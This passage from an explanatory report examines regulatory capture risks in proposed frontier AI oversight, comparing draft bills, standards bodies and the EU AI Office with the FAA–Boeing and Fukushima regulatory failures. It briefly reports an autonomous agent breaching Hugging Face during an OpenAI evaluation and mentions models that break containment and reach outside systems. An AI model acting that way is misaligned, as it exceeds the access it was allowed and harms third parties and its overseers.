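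| How to block a model | Several options, including a lawsuit with temporary restrictions | A court order |
| State laws | Override only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Override in specified areas |

The framework presented several of these ideas, including a court order, as options, so the draft did not contradict it on every point. The change on state laws is harder to reconcile with the framework. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, pointed out that by the framework's own standard the draft should not have overridden state laws at all.

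In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. A judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The bill would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stricter standards would need another act of Congress.

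Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, viewed the draft more favourably. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic some credit for proposing more than its rivals had. Bullock thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the subject, by giving auditors continuing work and better access to information. He found it weakest on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules, possibly because a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had reason to worry, having suspended access to two of its models that June because of export controls.

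Bullock still thought that a new bill should go further than FRONTIER, because political support for safety had grown so much since July. He was more critical of the unlicensed auditors, and predicted that they would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had put its business interests and its fear of the government ahead of safety. He and Bullock agreed on much of what the draft would do, but differed on how much weight to give the danger that a government would misuse a power to shut models down.

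The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Anthropic at first described the policies as "sensible". Within days the company had promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the fullest reply in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as legislation, and that the text did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. He also said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

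Cimino defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking models but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the casualty and damage threshold came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also pointed to two additions since June. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Even Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the text in early November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

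OpenAI's record on outside checks is also mixed. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal included independent audits. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, in letters to Massachusetts lawmakers, objected to the bill's AI language and recommended a requirement like the one in an Illinois bill. A company can support audits in principle and still oppose a particular law because it is badly written or expensive to obey. Each company's requests about the auditor's access, pay and appointment are more revealing, because those terms determine whether a mandatory audit is useful.

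### Is proposing a law capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a shift in policy, and Anthropic's draft has not produced one, since no part of it has become law. Legislators may ask a company to suggest wording and then ignore it. In late November Representative Lori Trahan, one of FRONTIER's two sponsors, outlined a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, moving away from the preemption Anthropic had proposed.

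The episode does supply some of the other evidence the test requires, which investigators usually lack. They would have a dated text, a record of what the company had proposed four months earlier, and a public explanation of the differences. If Congress later adopted the provision for unlicensed evaluators, investigators could compare the drafts and ask who had argued for it. They would still have to show that the provision harmed the public and that Anthropic knew it would. Bullock's explanation makes this difficult, because a company that sincerely fears abuse of power may ask for the same clause as one that wants to avoid inspection.

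Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a claim from unnamed sources that three senators had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the claim is true, one company considerably influenced the timing of a law that would bind it. Whether that influence was harmful depends on what Anthropic objected to, since it may have wanted some provisions strengthened. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still under way.

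The leak also helped correct the draft. Critics read the text within a day or two, and Anthropic answered them within a few more days. Critics would not have had that chance if the draft had stayed private until a legislator introduced it. Wei and colleagues report one expert's view that the stage before a proposal is written may matter most, because it determines what form the law takes. That expert worked in Europe, but the same is probably true in Washington.

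### Testers who depend on the companies they test

Outside evaluators need access to a model to test it, and unless a law requires otherwise, the developer can choose who gets access, when, and with which safeguards switched off. A tester who publishes an unwelcome result may get the next model later, or have less time to examine it. Testers can foresee this, so the developer does not have to threaten them. To address this problem, Anthropic's framework would give evaluators a right to see its most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and to receive reasonable answers to their questions. It would also leave them largely free to publish criticism, as long as they protected confidential information.

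Pay creates a similar pressure. The draft bill would forbid payment linked to an assessment's result, but an evaluator also has to think about next year's contract. Suppose a hypothetical small evaluator earns $5 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that contract by 40 percentage points. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $2 million a year, even though its fee was fixed in advance. Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove most of this cost only if developers also had no say in choosing the evaluator, because otherwise the evaluator would have the same reason to please them.

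The weaknesses in the October draft would make one another worse. Mowshowitz observes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Commerce would have to make a detailed case to a judge who owed it no deference. If the evaluator had missed the danger or understated it, officials might have no evidence to give the court. A stronger power to block models would not help much, because officials would not know when to use it.

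Testers and developers also recruit from the same small pool of people. One expert told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders in AI policy both lack industry ties and would turn down an industry job after leaving government. Another recalled asking a group of academics at an AI ethics conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had. Such people may be excellent judges of a model, and nobody has shown that their past work biases them. University researchers often need a company's computing power to study the largest models, so those who keep their distance from industry may know less about them.

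Government offices that check for conflicts of interest are poorly placed to assess them in AI. One expert said that their reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics staff do not know the companies or the kinds of job within them. Staff can easily identify an official's former employer, but they need more knowledge to recognise that a research grant, free computing time or a seat on an advisory board may matter just as much.

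Governments could instead do more of the testing themselves. Anthropic's framework describes this as the ideal and says a public testing body could eventually replace private evaluators. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, to reduce reliance on industry expertise. Public funding would remove the dependence on fees, but a government tester would still need a legal right of access and enough money to hire and keep people whom the developers also want.

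## How do current proposals for an AI regulator guard against capture?

American proposals for overseeing frontier developers range from a standards body that the developers would fund to a federal agency that could block a model's release. The European Union already has a regulator for general-purpose models, the AI Office. In every case the companies hold most of the money and expertise, so the risk of capture depends largely on who funds the regulator, who makes the appointments, who writes the tests, who can stop a model, and whether anyone examines the regulator itself.

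| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | Who writes the tests | Who can stop a model | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers | Unsettled; its model, FINRA, has a board with a public majority | The body | Possibly the body, once taking part is compulsory | The federal government |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers hire their own verifiers | The Commerce Secretary appoints the official who licenses verifiers | Verifiers, in plans the official approves | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Congress's audit office reviews the verifiers; courts review emergency orders |
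| New public agency | Usually taxpayers or licence fees | Usually the president or legislature | The agency | The agency, before release | The legislature and courts |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | European Commission | Mostly developers, under a code of practice | European Commission, usually after release | The Commission itself; EU courts |

### A standards body that developers would fund

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan for a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body would create the benchmarks itself.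 Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved effective, they would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States. The body could also slow the industry if needed, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026).

However, if a developer only had to submit its model for testing, and the model did not have to pass, the body could find a danger and be unable to prevent the release. Thirty days is also a short time to examine an unfamiliar system, so the testers might have to rely on results the developer had already produced.

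Leaders of rival companies praised Hassabis' proposal, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Stigler would have expected companies to like a regulator they pay for, but calling the proposal "thoughtful" does not commit them to following it.

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished.

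Public members must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a lasting concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and the board stops focusing on public priorities. For example, a professor might join an AI regulator's board with no industry ties and start consulting for a developer two years later. A rule that checked members' independence only on appointment would miss the change.

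FINRA's record is mixed. Some of the best evidence comes from Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, who studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of them found work in the industry within a year. FINRA licenses most of these advisers, so it appears to let many repeat offenders keep working. But the researchers could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, which a captured regulator might prefer to keep private. They also had no government agency doing the same job to compare FINRA with.

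In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board examined how its inspectors had missed Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud. It found that staff had received several credible warnings years earlier but had failed to follow them up properly, partly because they doubted that their authority covered his offshore deposits. Federal supervision by the SEC did not make up for FINRA's failure. SEC staff had suspected Stanford since the late 1990s, but the agency did not sue him until 2009.

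An AI standards body would also depend more on each member's fees than FINRA does. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel most of them without endangering its budget. If an AI body cost $200 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, a developer that threatened to leave while participation was voluntary would put $40 million a year at risk. If the five also had board seats, four could gain by delaying the fifth's release, and all five could gain from tests that no newcomer could afford.

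The Council on Foreign Relations compares developers paying for their own evaluation to banks paying for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining what counts as safe, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. This would stop companies from buying influence over the standard, but it would not give evaluators access to the models, which developers now grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements.

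An AI regulator might also have good reason to classify its test results, but outsiders could not then tell whether it had excused a dangerous model. A test showing how a model helps to make a weapon could produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA inspection has ever done.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. On 29 September, President Trump announced a much looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

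The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that hired a lenient auditor or ignored a strict one would risk only its reputation and the president's goodwill. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, Trump has rejected calls for new regulation, and Bessent wants the industry to police itself. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what responsibility the federal government should have for them.

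### The FRONTIER Act: a licence for the verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would also leave most of the checking to private bodies, but a government official would license these independent verification organisations (IVOs). That official would hold a new post, Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and would write minimum rules for developers' safety frameworks and receive reports of serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the clause creating the post sets no fixed term or qualifications.

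Developers could release a model without permission, but they would have to publish a report on its risks before or at release. Those above a certain size would also have to register each year and hire an auditor. The auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Only a "very large" developer would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. To qualify as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

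To get a licence, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry before granting the licence. IVOs would report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for industry ties. The bill leaves the details of these conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would issue regulations after inviting public comment. Developers could lobby over these regulations, which are meant to keep IVOs independent of them.

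IVOs are deliberately allowed to propose their own tests. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the developer chooses its IVO, so if two licensed IVOs use different tests, it can hire the one whose tests its models are more likely to pass. The Under Secretary could limit this by setting demanding minimum requirements for every assessment.

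The bill is stronger on what happens after an IVO finds something wrong. Developers must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on what it could examine. The IVO reports at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording before officials see the report. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary within 72 hours.

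In Laffont and Tirole's terms, these provisions make it harder to hide a finding once someone has recorded it, but they do less to stop an IVO from avoiding looking for one. The FRONTIER Act does let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier result. Using this power often and unpredictably would give every IVO a reason to be thorough.

The test IVOs apply is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. An IVO that wanted to please its client could accept a generous estimate of the benefits, perhaps from the developer's own economists, and approve a model it knew was dangerous. Critics would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to enforce, but nobody can yet measure a new model's risk precisely enough to apply one with confidence.

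### When a verifier loses its licence

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan seriously enough to impair its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it verified do not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete; or
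- it has broken its other duties under the bill.

Under the provision about unsafe models, if a model proves unsafe after an independent verification organization (IVO) has verified it, the IVO can keep its licence only if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and the developer's refusal to make that repair caused the failure. An IVO that approves every model therefore puts its business at risk.

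But catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor. A model with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster has about a 95 per cent chance of going five years without one. The IVO that approved it might earn fees throughout that time and look reliable. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence before a disaster, but only if someone discovered the weakness.

Revoking a licence could also be disruptive. If only three IVOs were licensed and one lost its licence, its clients would immediately need new verifiers, and the other two might not have enough staff to take them on. An Under Secretary might tolerate a poor IVO to avoid that disruption, even if no company had asked for leniency.

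This sanction is important because the bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to meet a high standard of proof. The immunity may help attract verifiers, since a single mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. But it also removes a check that would work even if the Under Secretary were captured.

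### Who would examine the Under Secretary?

Section 7 of the bill provides for a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand and identify anything that kept competitors out. It would also evaluate how independent they were from the AI industry and recommend changes to protect that independence. Such a review should find problems like an IVO that earned most of its income or recruited most of its staff from one developer.

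Section 7 does not require the GAO to assess whether the Under Secretary is effective. A GAO study might address the question indirectly, since weak verifiers would reflect badly on the official who licensed them. But if every verifier were honest and the Under Secretary took no action on their warnings, the market for verifiers would look healthy, and the GAO could complete the required review without mentioning the regulator's failure. Congress can request a wider GAO study at any time, but a committee friendly to the industry might never do so.

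The other reports that the bill requires come from the officials themselves. The Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly summary of safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress would also receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Commerce Department uses its power to issue them. These reports would show what officials had done, but a captured regulator is more likely to fail by not acting, such as by never ordering an assessment.

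The Secretary of Commerce can order a model stopped, and must consult the Under Secretary first but need not follow the advice. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. A developer that failed to persuade the Under Secretary's technical staff could therefore still avoid an order by persuading the Secretary, who is a politician.

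Another clause lets the Under Secretary raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers. Every two years the official must consider whether to raise them. Increases would spare ordinary companies as frontier training becomes more expensive. But the official must also consider more efficient algorithms, which can make a model dangerous with less computing power and so could justify a lower threshold. Companies could lobby for higher thresholds at every review, while advocates of lower ones would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

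Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a vote was possible in December. The bill had not become law at the beginning of December. Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who, according to Lau and colleagues, had not agreed to her changes.

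Trahan's outline would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, expand verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections would address Fathom's main criticism of the original, that government could do too little before a catastrophe was imminent. It would also create more decisions that developers have reason to influence. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation but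 warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

### A public agency that could refuse a release

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked for a regulator closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. The draft bill Anthropic circulated that autumn was considerably weaker, since it required a court order. A public agency would not need developers' fees to survive or their consent to run tests, provided Congress gave it money and a right of access.

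A regulator that licenses AI developers would be a valuable target for capture, because a single decision could delay a product worth billions of dollars. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a commission whose members would serve staggered terms. Because their appointments would expire in different years, neither a new president nor a company with influence over the president could replace the whole commission at once. Staggered terms offer less protection if the same industry influences appointments year after year.

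Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. High-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

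Testing in government facilities would make officials less dependent on the developer's account of its own model. The ownership rule might also reduce capture, because smaller companies have less money for lobbying and more reason to disagree with one another. But Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth at least $1 billion. That would expose the licensing decision to campaign money and let a company lobby hundreds of legislators instead of a few commissioners.

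Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Using an existing department would avoid the delay of building a new agency. Developers would also be less able to dominate the department because it has many duties besides AI, but for the same reason it might never acquire enough AI expertise to challenge them.

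### Rules already in force

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little record to judge them by.

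The EU AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Developers of the riskiest models evaluate their own models, and many follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted in consultation with the companies and others. The EU budget funds the AI Office, so it does not depend on fees. However, the office needs technical staff, and developers can pay them far more.

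The EU AI Act contains two checks on the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which makes it harder for officials to claim later that they weren't warned. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the Commission to evaluate the Office by August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and national governments on whether it has enough powers and resources. This is closer to an effectiveness review than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But the Office is part of the Commission, which might be more willing to ask for extra staff than to admit that it had been too lenient.

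American states have relied more on disclosure and outside auditors. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of whether developers comply with its safeguards, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over that law. A reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast expects federal bills on the same model to meet less resistance because the companies have already helped shape the requirements. If so, developers probably won't find those bills very demanding.

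Two Californian bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and it offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator notice repeated complaints about an auditor, but it would not stop a developer from choosing that auditor.

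### The case against licensing

Some critics doubt that better design can prevent capture and would rather not create a licensing power at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 that requiring permission in advance would favour large incumbents and slow their competitors. He would rely on existing agencies, courts and voluntary standards to deal with harms as they appear. His argument resembles Stigler's about control of entry. It is strongest over the long run, because companies that hold licences have a reason to defend the system even after its original purpose has gone.

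In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology policy writer Dean Ball proposed an alternative to a national agency. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If the industry captured one body, the others might still do their work, whereas capture of a national agency would affect the oversight of every developer. A developer that found certification too expensive could also release its model uncertified.

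Ball's system would not eliminate capture. The private bodies would compete for developers' business, and experiments in other industries suggest that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. The most reckless developer might also decline to join, which is tolerable for ordinary commercial risks but not for a model that could help cause mass deaths.

Supporters of licensing reply that without a regulator, developers alone decide how much risk the public will bear, and they do so while competing to release first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Hugging Face bore the consequences of a test that OpenAI had designed and supervised. The incident does not prove that a regulator would have prevented it. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, even the shutdown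 bill that followed excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others.

If an AI agency approved every application, developers would be making the safety decisions, as they do now. Capture would be strong, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, only if the agency also did harm of its own, such as keeping out new companies or falsely reassuring the public. Both harms are plausible but not inevitable. Even a regulator that developers heavily influenced could stop the worst model or force a company to disclose an accident.

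Opponents of licensing have a stronger argument when a law removes other protections. Without a federal regulator, developers still face state rules, lawsuits, and customers and employees who may leave. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and would shield verifiers from most claims. If developers then captured the Under Secretary, the public would already have lost some of these other protections. Trahan's plan to preserve stronger state laws would reduce the damage, because states could still enforce stricter standards.

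## What happened when safety regulators grew close to the firms they licensed?

Critics of AI licensing often cite agencies that approved something that later killed people. Official investigators have examined three such agencies in unusual detail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) supervised the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) supervised offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. All three could inspect companies and refuse permission, the main powers people now want for an AI regulator.

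### Aviation: the FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it delegate some of the checking to a company's own employees or to private bodies. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives judge whether designs meet FAA rules. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Such employees once answered directly to FAA engineers, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, they answer to managers inside the company.

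The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push a Lion Air jet's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a similar fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines jet and killed 157, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

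The fullest account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA made pilots of older 737s train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to stricter certification and more training, and an authorised representative agreed to the plan.

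| What people at Boeing knew | Since when | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | November 2012 | Investigators found no evidence that Boeing shared this |
| A redesign gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed | March 2016 | Officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
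| A representative was worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | June 2016 | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | August 2017 | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. It agreed to remove the software from the manual hours after Boeing's managers had approved the more powerful version, though the committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The simulator result was relevant because federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the result, and none reported it. Boeing said it had no duty to share it, and the committee accepted that not every such failure to report broke FAA rules. An AI developer's own testers would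 be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, so a licence could at least require them to send alarming results straight to the regulator.

The committee's staff called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". Much of the evidence about MCAS shows that Boeing withheld information from the FAA, but officials who don't know about a danger may still be trying to protect the public. The committee had better evidence of capture in other decisions, where FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, overruled FAA experts who had judged some Boeing designs potentially unsafe and in breach of the rules. At least one of these disputes was about lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787.

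Staff surveys also suggest a wider problem. In a draft FAA survey, 43 per cent of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 per cent believed it would not address safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded felt undue pressure. Both surveys could overstate the problem if unhappy employees were more likely to respond.

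A shortage of staff is the main alternative to capture as an explanation. The FAA delegated because it could not match Boeing's engineers in number or pay, and because Congress repeatedly passed laws telling it to delegate more. But aerospace companies had lobbied for those laws, so part of the shortage's effect may have been capture through Congress. Honest error also played a part. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer on the MAX, told investigators that he approved the MCAS redesign without knowing that the software used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. If so, the FAA might not have discovered the danger even if it had questioned him closely.

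The evidence fits what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. FAA managers favoured Boeing in several disputes, and delegation gave the company control over much of what the agency learned. Passengers were still far safer than they would have been without any aircraft certification.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency approves each authorised representative and can penalise managers who interfere with the representatives' work. The act also added requirements to document safety assessments and study how pilots will respond, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026).

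Congress softened one part of the act within two years. The original text barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. The FAA had already let Boeing leave such a system off the MAX, partly because of the cost. Boeing asked for relief for the last two versions of the plane, and Congress lifted the deadline in exchange for better sensors and alerts. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to make these changes to the MAX aircraft they already fly.

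The main reform has lasted so far. In an August 2026 statement on the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. On 20 October it approved the MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements. The FAA has also returned some routine work to Boeing. Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that from July the company could again issue airworthiness certificates for all its new MAX and 787 aircraft. The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

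An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so this change would not let Boeing approve another system like MCAS. But factory checks matter too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, partly blamed weak FAA supervision of Boeing's production.

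### Nuclear power: NISA, TEPCO and Fukushima

NISA inspected Japan's nuclear plants and decided whether their safety measures were adequate. From its creation in 2001, it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between safety jobs and other jobs in the ministry, so an official who ordered an expensive shutdown might soon be working for people who needed that reactor to run.

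The utilities had more expertise than NISA, and they lobbied together through the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, resisted new safety rules because they could interrupt operations and help residents who sued. Before introducing a rule, regulators routinely asked the companies what they wanted. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body that checked the ministry's work, asked the utilities to draft its reasons for not requiring them to prepare for a long blackout.

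A blackout is dangerous because a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and the pumps need electricity. By 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA did not order TEPCO to fix this. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres. The company asked a committee of engineers to study the question further instead of building new protection, and gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled the cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

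Japan's parliament, the Diet, then appointed the first independent commission in its history, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012). The commission finished its work about six months after its members were appointed. The members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture.

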